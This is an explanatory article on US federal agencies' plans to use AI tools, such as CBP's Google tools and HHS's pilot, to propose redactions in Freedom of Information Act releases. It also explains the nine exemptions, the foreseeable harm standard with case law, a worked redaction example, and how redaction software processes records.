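# AI-recommended redactions in US Freedom of Information Act requests

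## What federal agencies plan to do with AI in FOIA requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from US federal agencies. Before releasing a record, agency staff read it and remove the parts that the law allows them to withhold. On September 26, 2026, the Washington Post published an investigation into plans to have artificial intelligence (AI) mark the passages to black out and employees check the marks. Dent (2026) covered the story for the technology site Engadget on September 28, in *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents*, and warned that agencies might end up withholding even more than they do now.

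On the same day, Yildirim (2026) summarized the Post's findings for Gizmodo in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was acquiring a tool from Google, while the Interior Department was using tools from Microsoft and the Justice Department had tools from Veritone. Health and Human Services (HHS) was developing its own tool, FRED, with a contractor Yildirim does not name. FOIA offices would gradually use more AI, and employees would still review the software's recommendations. David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Post that the government could gain "a very powerful tool for secrecy."

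### How a request becomes a release

Anyone, including foreigners, companies and reporters, may file a FOIA request without giving a reason. The law covers executive branch agencies but not Congress or the federal courts. An agency must release the requested records it holds unless one of nine exemptions applies. According to MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, the exemptions protect interests such as personal privacy, national security and law enforcement.

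Suppose a traveler wants CBP's records of an airport inspection. The traveler submits a written request describing the records. DHS has generally required electronic filing since January 22, 2026, under its final rule *Privacy Act of 1974* (2025), which also covers FOIA requests. The FOIA office logs the request and searches the places likely to hold such records, such as a case database or officers' email. It must be able to show that the search was reasonably calculated to find all the relevant documents. Sunshine Week's *AI Meets FOIA Law* (2026) lists this among the duties an agency would still have when using AI. Staff then discard duplicates and anything outside the request, leaving the responsive records.

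Staff now read these records line by line and redact them. A redaction is the removal of part of a record before release, usually shown as a black or white box with the exemption marked on or beside it. In the traveler's file, a box might cover another passenger's name or the description of a screening technique. The agency must release whatever staff can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A supervisor, a lawyer or another agency may review the result before release. A requester who disagrees with it can appeal within the agency and then sue.

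The agency has 20 working days to respond and can extend the deadline somewhat in unusual circumstances, but requesters sometimes wait months. They also complain about the records they receive. Yildirim's example is the Justice Department's release of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Representative Jamie Raskin complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions" in them, while other passages exposed information about victims. Congress had ordered that release through a separate law, not FOIA, but a FOIA office can make the same two mistakes: over-redaction, which is withholding what the law requires an agency to release, and under-redaction, such as releasing a victim's name.

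Software can be used at nearly any of these steps, so "AI in FOIA" covers quite different jobs. When a tool marks a sentence for withholding, the requester can see the redaction box and dispute it. But if a tool wrongly sorts a whole document as irrelevant, the requester may never learn that the document exists.

### The plan at Customs and Border Protection

*ঝক্কি কমাতে নথি সম্পাদনায় এআই ব্যবহার করবে মার্কিন সরকার* (bdnews24, 2026), which relays the Engadget article in Bengali, reports that the Post found the CBP plan in documents on GitHub, a site for sharing code and files. Under the plan, Google's tools would pick out information for FOIA officers to remove from the records, and DHS employees would then review those recommendations so that requesters receive accurate and complete information. The government expects the automation to "significantly reduce" processing times, as quoted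 by Yildirim.

With this software, the officer starts from a page that already has boxes marking proposed redactions. The officer must accept, change or reject each one, and also catch anything the software missed. Neither Yildirim nor the French news site 24matins names the Google product or explains how it selects passages.

DHS planned to use the tools on files representing more than 10% of FOIA requests, or about 100,000 to 140,000 "documents", by the end of September 2026, according to 24matins' *L'IA va aider l'État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026).

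The word "documents" is doubtful. DHS received more than a million requests in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. The range of 100,000 to 140,000 is 10% to 14% of a million, which agrees with "more than 10%" if both figures refer to requests across the whole department. If they referred to documents across the department, each request would have to yield about one document on average. Some requests do, such as those for a single record of the requester's own travel, but a request for emails or contracts can yield hundreds.

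The figures can also fit if "documents" is correct and the percentage refers only to CBP's requests. CBP received 178,517 requests in fiscal 2024, about a fifth of the DHS total, according to Law Street Media's *How the Media Probes Trump's Trade and Immigration Enforcement*. A tenth of CBP's requests is roughly 18,000, so 100,000 to 140,000 documents would come to between six and eight per request, which is unremarkable.

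The target probably still means requests across all of DHS, since both sources that relay it describe it as the department's and the arithmetic matches almost exactly. But if only CBP has the Google tools, 100,000 to 140,000 requests would be 56% to 78% of everything CBP receives in a year, a very large share for a new tool to start with. Either other parts of DHS were also going to take part, or the target was much smaller than it looks. The two readings differ by a factor of six or more in the number of requesters affected, so anyone who cites the figure should say that its unit is uncertain.

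The best candidate for the file on GitHub is the federal AI use case inventory, which combines the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish. The White House budget office compiles it and posts it on GitHub, and Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that the 2025 edition would go there too. Each entry describes a single use. FedScoop reported that HHS listed an AI agent (software that carries out a multi-step task by itself) for FOIA responses at its Health Resources and Services Administration. DHS listed AI that would "streamline the identification and redaction of sensitive content" in FOIA documents, and FedScoop found it still in a pre-deployment phase in the summer of 2026. The DHS entry may well be the Google plan, but this is a guess based on its subject and where it was published, since the wording FedScoop quotes mentions neither Google nor a target.

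The September reports also don't show whether DHS met its target, because they appeared in the last days before the deadline. A tool not yet in use that summer would have had to be deployed quickly. The department's annual FOIA report might eventually give a count, but DHS published its fiscal 2025 report only in the summer of 2026, about nine months after that year ended. On the same timetable, the fiscal 2026 report would appear in mid-2027. Until DHS publishes a figure, the CBP project counts as a plan with a target date rather than an established practice.

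### Earlier tools and the rest of Homeland Security

FOIA offices had tried such software for years. MITRE built a tool for FOIA analysts after finding that commercial products managed documents but virtually none helped analysts with the exemptions. Slides in the National Academies' *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* describe AI that sorted government cables for declassification and a plan to extend it to FOIA work. In 2024 MuckRock, a news site that also helps people file requests, found FOIAXpress, Nuix and Relativity named in agencies' FOIA reports. These products handled tedious jobs such as removing duplicates and news articles. An attorney at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told MuckRock that software could be very efficient at finding every phone number in a set of documents but should not make decisions that depend on context. Several of the newer projects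 are aimed at decisions of that kind.

The table lists CBP's plan alongside the other current projects. Several of the HHS entries come from the technology section of HHS's 2026 report on its FOIA program.

| Agency | Tool and supplier | Task | Stage in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBP (DHS) | Google tools | Marks passages for redaction | Planned, with a target for the end of September | 24matins |
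| CBP (DHS) | RelativityOne | Tags documents as relevant or not | In use | FedScoop |
| DHS | SecureRelease with AI tools, Deloitte | Platform for FOIA work | Contract intended | FedScoop |
| Interior | Microsoft tools | Spots possible attorney-client exchanges | In use | 24matins |
| Justice | aiWARE, Veritone | Redacts video | In use | 24matins |
| HHS | FRED, contractor not named | Supports FOIA redaction | In development | Yildirim |
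| Office of the Secretary (HHS) | Language-model tool | Judges responsiveness and identifies exemptions | Pilot | HHS |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (HHS) | In-house disclosure analysis tool | Helps review and redact large sets of documents | Proof of concept | HHS |
| National Institutes of Health (HHS) | Licensed video software | Tracks and masks faces | In use | HHS |
| Health Resources and Services Administration (HHS) | AI agent | Helps with FOIA responses | Pre-deployment | FedScoop |
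| Food and Drug Administration (HHS) | Not named | Limited help for staff | Exploratory | 24matins |

RelativityOne is a commercial platform for reviewing large sets of documents. FedScoop traced its use in CBP's FOIA division through a privacy assessment that DHS approved in 2024. One feature "learns" from reviewers' decisions and can then "independently" tag documents as relevant or not. DHS's AI inventory lists the platform among common commercial products and classes it as a knowledge retrieval system. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that this description omits the capability that ought to draw scrutiny. His criticism of the description is fair, but the assessment shows only what the software can do, not whether CBP lets its tags stand without a human check. An overseer who asks CBP only about redaction would miss this tool, because it tags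 documents for relevance before anyone redacts them.

The Deloitte project is at an earlier stage. On June 10, 2026, DHS announced in its *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* (2026) that it planned to buy SecureRelease, a customized online platform for FOIA work, from Deloitte Financial Advisory Services without a competition. The purchase would also cover enhancements, including AI tools. The agreement would run for one year, with options for two more. DHS cited a rule for cases where only one supplier can provide what an agency needs at the required quality. It gave other firms two weeks to show that a competition would serve the government better.

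Earlier that year, nearly 40 vendors had shown their products at a NextGen FOIA Tech Showcase, and FedScoop reported that nearly 85% of them highlighted AI. The products included tools for masking audio, redacting text, scanning documents for relevance and filling in required fields, as well as chatbots for the online reading rooms where agencies post released records. With more than 30 firms offering AI for FOIA work, it is hard to believe that only one could supply it. The justification makes more sense if the customized platform is unique and the AI is an addition to it, and the notice can be read that way. DHS did not specify in the notice what the AI tools would do or how they would relate to Google's, so CBP could in principle end up with proposed redactions from two systems. A notice of intent is also not a contract, and DHS kept the right to decide either way.

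### Interior and Justice

Interior's use is narrower. Its Microsoft tools look for exchanges that attorney-client privilege may protect, which in a FOIA office means confidential advice between an agency's officials and its lawyers. 24matins reports that the tools spot such exchanges, while bdnews24 reports that they delete the confidential material. The first description is safer. Software can easily find every email with a lawyer on it, but somebody still has to read what the lawyer wrote, because a lawyer's name in the address line does not make a message privileged.

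The Justice Department uses Veritone's aiWARE to redact video. A name in a text needs one box, but a bystander's face in a video must be covered in every frame where it appears. Following a moving face is tedious for people and comparatively easy for machines. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI, which is part of the department, also had redaction tools among its AI uses in 2025, but doesn't connect them with FOIA or Veritone. The department has said that its published AI inventory is incomplete because it withholds some information under existing restrictions, so it may have redaction tools that the inventory doesn't list.

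### Health and Human Services and the identity of FRED

HHS has the most varied projects because its component agencies run their own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and its information technology office are building a tool limited to three exemptions that come up often in the agency's records: confidential business information, personal privacy, and privacy in law-enforcement files. Usability tests with analysts were to begin early in fiscal 2026 (autumn 2025). The agency already searches email with Microsoft Purview and with Relativity, products of the type lawyers use to sort evidence before a trial. The National Institutes of Health has licensed software that tracks and masks a face throughout a recording and lets a reviewer work on six videos at once.

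The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been more cautious. According to 24matins, it is exploring limited uses of AI under controlled conditions to help staff process files. In its 2026 report, HHS lists a new FOIA platform for the FDA, wider use of commercial search tools, and continuing work on technology to redact record types that only the FDA holds. HHS does not describe any of these as AI.

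The department's most ambitious plan is in its headquarters, the Office of the Secretary, which is piloting a tool based on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The pilot is meant to test how well the tool identifies responsive records and the exemptions that apply to them. HHS also planned to merge six of its nine FOIA request centers, including the Secretary's, into one processing and tracking system during 2026. If the pilot succeeds, HHS could use the merged system to extend the tool to the other five centers.

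HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes what seems to be the same pilot in more detail. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which is the department's label, not a technical description. The system takes in records in many formats, finds duplicates, assists with the responsiveness review and proposes redactions, each with a reason. HHS had also just connected it to agency record systems so that FOIA staff could search them directly. The software does the first level of review and analysts do the second, and HHS states that analysts review and approve every suggestion. The pilot covers much more than the CBP plan, which, as the press described it, concerns only redaction.

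HHS presents the pilot as part of a campaign called Radical Transparency. On November 24, 2026, it launched a website of that name that puts tens of thousands of government records in one searchable place (HHS, 2026). Six days later, Robles (2026) reported on the site and the AI tests together in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*. The system in the overview is therefore very probably the one HHS described in November.

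It is harder to say whether it is also FRED. In a notice for a FOIA redaction tool pilot, HHS named Anata as the contractor and said the company's language models were trained on HHS records. HHS also acknowledged that the system "has not been successfully deployed in similar federal environments", only in other settings. An HHS privacy assessment covers an Anata AI Redaction Suite for FOIA requests, with functions much like those in the overview. Anata could easily be the contractor that Yildirim does not name.

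FRED is probably the Secretary's pilot under another name, but this identification is based on resemblance, and confirming it would take a contract or inventory entry that uses the name FRED. HHS does not use that name when it describes the pilot. According to the notice, Anata also owns its redaction engine and holds exclusive rights to it, which is hard to reconcile with press accounts of a tool that HHS is developing as its own. The in-house project at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services would fit those accounts at least as well, although its scope is smaller.

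## How to decide whether a passage may be withheld

The legal test for a redaction is the same whether a person or a program draws the box. FOIA is section 552 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, and an officer can work through it as five questions:

1. Is the record responsive? The requester must have sent a request that "reasonably describes such records".
2. Does an exemption cover this passage? FOIA lists nine kinds of "matters" that agencies need not release.
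3. Would release do harm? An agency may withhold exempt information only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm" an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release.
4. What can staff separate and release? "Any reasonably segregable portion of a record shall be provided".
5. How must staff mark the deletion? The amount deleted and the exemption "shall be indicated on the released portion of the record".

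If the requester sues, the agency has to prove that it may withhold the passage.

Agencies judge whether a record as a whole is responsive. According to *Hot Topics in Federal FOIA* (McCraw and Townsend, 2023), a guide by two media lawyers, a request is clear enough if an employee who knows the subject can understand it and find the records with reasonable effort. FOIA defines a search as a review of records "manually or by automated means", so agencies may use software to search. But an officer cannot black out a paragraph in a responsive record merely because it is off topic. FOIA "does not authorize withholding of information" except on the grounds in the statute, and irrelevance is not one of them.

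The officer also has to know whose record it is, which may not be clear from the record alone. In a 2022 case that McCraw and Townsend describe, the Secret Service held visitor and scheduling records from Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. An appeals court ruled that they were not agency records because Trump's transition team had indicated that it meant to keep control of them.

### The nine exemptions

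| Exemption | What it covers | What the officer may need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information classified to protect national defense or foreign policy | Whether the classification is proper |
| 2 | Matters related solely to an agency's internal personnel rules and practices | Whether the matter concerns only personnel |
| 3 | Information that another statute exempts | Which statute applies and what it covers |
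| 4 | Trade secrets, and privileged or confidential business information from outside the government | How the owner treats the information |
| 5 | Memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain | When the agency decided, and what part the record played |
| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, if release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy | Who the person is, and what the public would learn |
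| 7 | Law enforcement records, if release risks (A) interfering with enforcement, (B) an unfair trial, (C) an unwarranted invasion of privacy, (D) exposing a confidential source, (E) revealing techniques or guidelines, or (F) endangering someone | The state of the case, the people in it and what is already public |
| 8 | Reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions, for their regulators | Who prepared the report, and for whom |
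| 9 | Geological and geophysical information about wells | Whether the data concern a well |

Few offices handle bank examinations or well data, so a general redaction tool will mostly be used for the exemptions covering personal privacy (6 and 7(C)), business information (4), law enforcement techniques (7(E)) and internal deliberations (5). These exemptions differ in how much an officer can decide just by reading the page.

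### Personal privacy: Exemptions 6 and 7(C)

Names, addresses and passport numbers are easy to find in a text, but to decide whether the agency may withhold one under Exemption 6 or 7(C), the officer must weigh the person's privacy against what the public would learn about the government's work. Exemption 6 applies only if release would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy. Exemption 7(C), which covers only law enforcement records, is easier for an agency to use because it applies if release "could reasonably be expected" to be an unwarranted invasion.

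FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarizes two rulings from March 2026 that show how much this depends on context. In one, a group asked for the name of every employee in an HHS office that handles claims for COVID-19 injuries. HHS named the director and deputy director but withheld the names of the 35 people below them. The judge upheld the withholding because staff had received threats and the junior names would add little to public understanding. A program that searches for names would not distinguish among the 37 in a staff list.

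In the other case, the Washington Post wanted crash reports on cars with driver-assistance systems, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had withheld the crash locations. The judge considered the privacy interest barely more than trivial because a crash's coordinates do not identify anyone by themselves, but wanted more information before weighing that interest against the public interest. Even if an address is clearly private in a personnel file, it may not be in a crash database.

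A requester's public-interest argument can also fail. In *Am. First Legal Found. v. U.S. Dep't of Just* (U.S. District Court for D.C., 2025), a conservative legal group wanted records of one man's sentencing to test whether prosecutors treated January 6 rioters more harshly than participants in the 2020 George Floyd protests. The court accepted that releasing an internal memo could expose the man to harassment or harm, according to the Department of Justice's *Am. First Legal Found. v. DOJ* (2025).

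### Business information: Exemption 4

A sales figure alone doesn't show whether the company keeps it private. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing such information would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. As McCraw and Townsend recount, the lower courts ordered release because the evidence of competitive harm was too weak. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that no such evidence was necessary. Under its ruling, commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

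An officer can rarely confirm any of this from the document. A "confidential" stamp is a clue, but in the crash-report case the judge held that manufacturers' requests for confidential treatment, and the agency's decisions to grant them, were not enough by themselves. The judge looked at how each company treated its own information, not at industry habits. The agency could withhold Tesla's accident narratives, partly because Tesla had filed its own evidence, but it had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information. In another March 2026 case in the FOIA Advisor summaries, the National Cancer Institute's evidence was insufficient because its witness had not explained how they knew a medical journal's privacy practices.

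Competitive harm has since become relevant again through the foreseeable harm standard, which Congress enacted in 2016. The Argus Leader had sued before then, so the justices did not consider the standard. The judge in the Tesla case did, and asked whether release would cause "genuine harm" to the company's economic or business interests and so discourage others from giving the government similar information. That question remained in dispute for Tesla's data on the conditions in which its system is designed to operate. An officer who wants to use Exemption 4 should therefore ask the company how it treats the information and what it would lose if the agency released it.

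### Law enforcement techniques: Exemption 7(E)

Exemption 7(E) protects "techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions", as well as guidelines if releasing them could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. A program can recognize that a sentence describes screening or surveillance, but it can't tell from the sentence whether the public already knows the method. Public and secret methods can appear a few lines apart in the same manual. The Eighth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, described a largely public section of an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual from which the IRS had redacted "unique" procedures for authentication.

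Courts require little proof under this exemption, but an agency has to offer some. In March 2026 a judge let the Justice Department withhold details of deputies' assignments and communications during inmate transport. The department had shown logically how release might help someone evade the law, though the judge complained that it still had not engaged properly with the exemption's text. A day earlier, another judge had rejected an IRS claim because the agency never identified the technique involved. A third judge declined to adopt the Eighth Circuit's stricter test, which requires an agency to show an "actual expectation of harm".

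Agencies have also used the exemption for records about AI. The IRS claimed it for much of the information in "data cards" on its AI models. On October 14, 2026, a judge granted the agency's motion only in part, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

### Internal deliberations and legal advice: Exemption 5

Exemption 5 depends most on facts that are not on the page. It lets an agency withhold internal records that a legal privilege would let it keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. These privileges include attorney-client privilege and work-product privilege, which protects material prepared for litigation. Deliberative process privilege protects the discussion that leads up to a decision, but an agency cannot use it for records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

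The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has unusual influence over these questions because any requester may sue there. Its fullest account of the deliberative process privilege is Judge Millett's opinion in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021). In 2007, an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press employee to trick a student who was emailing bomb threats into clicking a link. The ruse became public in 2014, and the Reporters Committee and the Associated Press requested the FBI's records about such impersonation.

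The deliberative process privilege applies only if a record is both predecisional and deliberative. A predecisional record was created before the agency's final decision on the matter. A deliberative record was written to help the agency form its position and reflects the "give-and-take" of consultation.

Neither a date nor the word "draft" settles these questions. The FBI had withheld draft slides for a White House presentation, but Millett found them not deliberative because they only explained an existing policy. The FBI had also withheld its corrections to a draft report by the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The corrections came before the final report, but the FBI made them on a form that had space only for the location of an error, the error and the correct fact. The government had not shown that making these corrections involved any deliberation.

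The court did, however, treat emails about a letter to the New York Times as predecisional, because Congress and the press were pressing the FBI to change a policy and officials were still discussing how to keep it. Someone reading the emails alone could easily have thought the decision was over, since in the letter the FBI's director, James Comey, defended the policy, which was already in force.

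The Supreme Court made a similar distinction the same year in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*. It protected draft opinions on how a proposed environmental rule would affect endangered species, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had changed its proposal in response to their conclusions. As Millett explains the case, a document's place in the sequence matters less than whether it communicates a position the agency has settled on.

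Agencies usually have to release facts even from a deliberative record, unless the facts would reveal the deliberations. Millett calls the difference between fact and opinion a "rough guide." The protection typically covers recommendations from staff to a superior, but it can also cover the superior's side of the discussion. It ends if the agency expressly adopts the text in its final decision. To check that, an officer needs the decision, which may be in another file and may date from months later.

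Legal privileges raise the same difficulty. In March 2026 a judge privately read the Department of Veterans Affairs' disputed records and found that two conveyed no confidential information between a lawyer and a client. Work-product privilege depends on why someone prepared the document, so another judge accepted it for Justice Department emails and a memo but not for charts that officials had prepared for a presidential transition.

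### Foreseeable harm

Congress added the foreseeable harm standard in 2016 because it worried that agencies were overusing exemptions, especially the deliberative process privilege. The standard applies to requests made after June 30, 2016. According to Millett, an agency must link a specific harm to the specific information it withholds. For deliberative records, it must explain how release "would", not "could", damage its deliberations. Speculation and fear of embarrassment are not enough. An agency may group similar records, but it must explain the harm that releasing each group would cause.

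Her court applied the privilege and the harm standard separately:

| Records | Privileged? | Harm shown? | Could the agency withhold them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails about Comey's letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emails about changing the undercover policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts of the inspector general's report | Yes | No | No |
| FBI's factual corrections | Not shown | No | No |
| Draft slides on existing policy | No | No | No |

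The drafts of the inspector general's report were privileged, but the Justice Department had defended withholding them only with general statements about candor and public confusion. The FBI's main statement was no better, with two paragraphs meant to cover all its deliberative records. Millett compared part of it with an FBI statement from 2008, before the standard existed, and found much the same wording. A reason that HHS's pilot tool attaches to a proposed redaction has the same defect if it only restates the purpose of the exemption, however fluently it is written.

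The district court eventually ruled for the government in June 2022, finding the agencies' showing of harm sufficient, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). So a loss on foreseeable harm doesn't always lead to release, because an agency may get another chance to explain itself.

*Amara Emuwa v. DHS* shows what counts as a sufficient explanation for withholding a passage. Asylum officers at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services interview applicants and recommend to a supervisor whether to grant asylum. The agency released the factual parts of four of these assessments but withheld the officers' analysis. Judge Katsas (2024) upheld this for the D.C. Circuit. The agency's chief FOIA officer had explained that officers would write less candidly if they expected publication, and that applicants could use the analysis to fabricate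 better evidence. She did not have to discuss each assessment separately because the four were alike in every relevant way. By contrast, a court found CBP's explanation inadequate in a ruling quoted in FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, because CBP had said only that release would "undermine the attorney-client privilege".

Judges do not apply the foreseeable-harm standard evenly. In a March 2026 case against the Environmental Protection Agency, the court did not require a separate finding of harm under Exemptions 5 and 6, according to FOIA Advisor. Rulings on Exemption 7(E) conflict. *Court opinion issued July 12, 2021* (Blutstein, 2021) reports that a district judge held that the standard did not apply to 7(E), while the judge who rejected the IRS claim in March 2026 faulted the agency for ignoring foreseeable harm. The later ruling fits the statute better, because Congress wrote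 the standard for any interest protected by "an exemption" and made no exception for the techniques that 7(E) covers.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act*, Ryan Mulvey considers the 2016 reforms inadequate and argues that judges often accept agency statements uncritically. He may well be right about the courts, but a FOIA officer has the same duty whether or not a judge will check. The officer should record the expected harm for every exempt passage, or name the law that forbids release.

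### Separating and marking

An exempt phrase does not make the whole sentence or page exempt. The U.S. Code requires an agency to consider partial release whenever it cannot release a record in full, and to take "reasonable steps" to separate the parts it can release. Judges presume that an agency has done this, but the agency may not rely on conclusory statements, as a ruling reproduced by the legal site Cetient explains.

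Having too many records to review by hand does not necessarily justify withholding all of them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held about 7.8 million short comments from people reporting on their health after a COVID-19 vaccination. Many contained names, birthdates or Social Security numbers, and the agency withheld all the comments, saying it lacked the staff to separate them by hand. *Case Law Developments* (2025), published by ASAP, an association of FOIA professionals, reports that a Texas court ordered the CDC in January 2024 to review the comments, redact the personal information and release the rest. Software is well suited to this work because the comments, at 250 characters or less, contain a limited range of identifiers.

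An agency can sometimes replace a detail instead of deleting it. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to follow individual cases through immigration databases, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement objected that its identification numbers could expose people. FOIA does not require agencies to create new records, but an appeals court held in 2023 that substituting anonymous identifiers would not create one. McCraw and Townsend call the ruling an unusual victory for a requester. A redaction tool that only draws boxes over text would lose the links between one person's entries.

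Agencies may have no duty to separate material properly withheld under Exemption 3. In April 2026 a district judge repeated an earlier view that the 2016 amendments removed that duty. The outcome did not depend on this view because the agency had done an adequate review anyway, and an officer would be unwise to rely on it to skip that review.

Staff must then show how much they deleted and under which exemption, "at the place in the record where such deletion is made" if technically feasible. They may leave out the marking only if it would harm an interest that the exemption protects. A requester who sees a box marked "(b)(5)" therefore knows which exemption the agency used, but not which privilege it claimed or what harm it expects.

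The letter that accompanies the records must give the agency's reasons for a denial and, generally, an estimate of how much it withheld. Foster (2026) argues in *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions* that the reasons must be sufficient for a reasonable requester to evaluate the agency's claim, and that agencies routinely send boilerplate instead. The letter must also give the name and title or position of each person responsible for the denial, so naming a software program does not meet the requirement.

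### A worked example

Suppose a reporter asks CBP for emails about passenger inspections at one airport in March 2026. The search finds this invented message from a frontline officer to a supervisor:

> Officer Dana Ruiz handled the inspection. The traveler's passport number is X00000000. Our system flagged him because he paid cash for a one-way ticket less than six hours before departure. I recommend that we stop using this rule at the airport. The inspection took 47 minutes and we found nothing illegal. CBP may refer any arriving traveler for further inspection.

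The email is responsive. The FOIA officer inquires and learns that inspectors at the airport have received threats and that CBP has never disclosed the six-hour rule. The supervisor had not yet decided whether to keep the rule when the email arrived, and no later decision adopts the email's wording. The email's last sentence appears word for word on CBP's website.

1. The officer's name: withhold the name under Exemptions 6 and 7(C) and release the rest of the sentence. Ruiz is a junior employee, the threats make the harm concrete, and the name would reveal little about how CBP works. The balance could change if Ruiz ran the airport's operations or if the reporter were investigating misconduct by Ruiz.
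2. The passport number: withhold only the number, under the same exemptions. It reveals nothing about CBP, and a thief could use it to impersonate the traveler.
3. The screening method: withhold the words after "because" under Exemption 7(E). Many people may guess that a cash purchase attracts attention, but the six-hour limit would tell a smuggler how early to buy a ticket.
4. The recommendation: withhold the words after "recommend" under Exemption 5. This is the closest call. The sentence is advice to a supervisor on an open question, much like the asylum assessments. CBP also has a specific harm to point to: it needs inspectors to report rules that work badly, and they would be less willing to criticize a rule still in use if the criticism might be published. A general claim about frank discussion would not be enough.
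5. The plain fact: release it. It sits next to a recommendation, but it does not reveal the discussion, and the traveler is not named.
6. The public sentence: release it, since CBP has already published exactly this information. If the website only said something similar, the officer would have to consider the exemptions afresh. Courts usually treat an official disclosure as covering only the exact same information, according to McCraw and Townsend.

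The reporter receives this:

> Officer ██████ (b)(6), (b)(7)(C) handled the inspection. The traveler's passport number is ██████ (b)(6), (b)(7)(C). Our system picked him out because ████████████████████ (b)(7)(E). I recommend ████████████████ (b)(5). The inspection took 47 minutes and we found nothing illegal. CBP may refer any arriving traveler for further inspection.

If the traveler had made the request and proved his identity, CBP would have no privacy reason to withhold his passport number. The email's text would be the same, so a tool would also need to know who made the request.

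## How software produces a proposed redaction

Before software shows an officer a proposed redaction, it converts the file to text, compares it with its copies and checks it against the request. Products differ in the order of these steps and in how much they automate. To illustrate the steps, suppose a search finds the invented CBP email about Officer Ruiz in the sender's and supervisor's mailboxes, in a thread where the supervisor forwarded it to a colleague, and as a printout scanned into a case file.

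### From the mailbox to the released page

The software first extracts the text. The emails already contain text, along with the sender, recipients and time. The scan is a picture, so the software has to use optical character recognition to infer each character from its shape. Mistakes at this stage affect the later steps. If the software reads the zeros in the passport number as the letter O, a rule that searches for digits will miss the number, even though a person would spot it immediately.

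The software then removes duplicates. It can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each file, and identical files always produce the same hash. For the two mailbox copies, it may need to compare sender, time and text instead, because mail systems attach different technical data to each copy. The scan and the forwarded thread only partly match the original.

Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, classes sorting and de-duplication as low risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, because AI does these jobs fairly well and mistakes don't have very serious consequences. That is fair for exact copies, but an office that keeps only one of several near-duplicates can lose information, such as a supervisor's handwritten note that exists only on the printout. Showing the reviewer near-duplicates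 side by side is safer.

The software then sorts responsive records from the rest. Keyword search is the traditional method, but in large collections of email it returns many irrelevant messages and misses many relevant ones, according to Jason Baron's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing* (2023). Baron, who teaches at the University of Maryland and was the first director of litigation at the National Archives, recommends technology-assisted review, which lawyers already use in large lawsuits. Reviewers label some documents as relevant or not, a model trained on those labels ranks the remaining documents, and the reviewers correct it as they go. The RelativityOne feature at CBP that "learns" from reviewers' decisions is an example of this method.

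Lawyers have good reason to trust technology-assisted review for finding documents. GovCIO Media's *How Tech-Assisted Review is Transforming FOIA* reports that the retired magistrate judge John Facciola told a panel that research by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack had shown "beyond question" that it is more effective than manual review. But their evidence comes from requests for relevant documents in litigation, so it doesn't show that software can apply exemptions equally well.

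The software looks for passages to withhold and attaches an exemption to each. A simple product uses a lookup table that assigns "(b)(6)" to every passport number. It adds "(b)(7)(C)" only if Customs and Border Protection compiled the record for law enforcement, which an officer can specify once for the whole request. For Exemption 5, the address lines help show whether the author and every recipient work in the executive branch. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020) describes a manual process in which staff check this first. A newspaper article attached to an email fails that test, even if its subject is sensitive.

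Many tools also give the reviewer a score or a reason for a proposed redaction. A statistical model can give a passage a score, such as 0.8, and the office sets the threshold above which the software proposes a redaction. Lowering the threshold produces more proposed redactions and fewer misses. A language model can instead write a sentence or two of explanation. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, warn that such explanations are plausible but not necessarily correct, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the redaction is justified.

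The software can then copy a redaction to every identical passage in the release. This prevents an officer's name from being redacted in one copy of an email but left visible in another. Automatic copying works much better for passport numbers than for advice, because the same advice can need different treatment in different places. If the supervisor had replied with a final decision that expressly adopted the email's recommendation, Exemption 5 would no longer protect the adopted text, and a copied "(b)(5)" box would withhold something CBP had to release.

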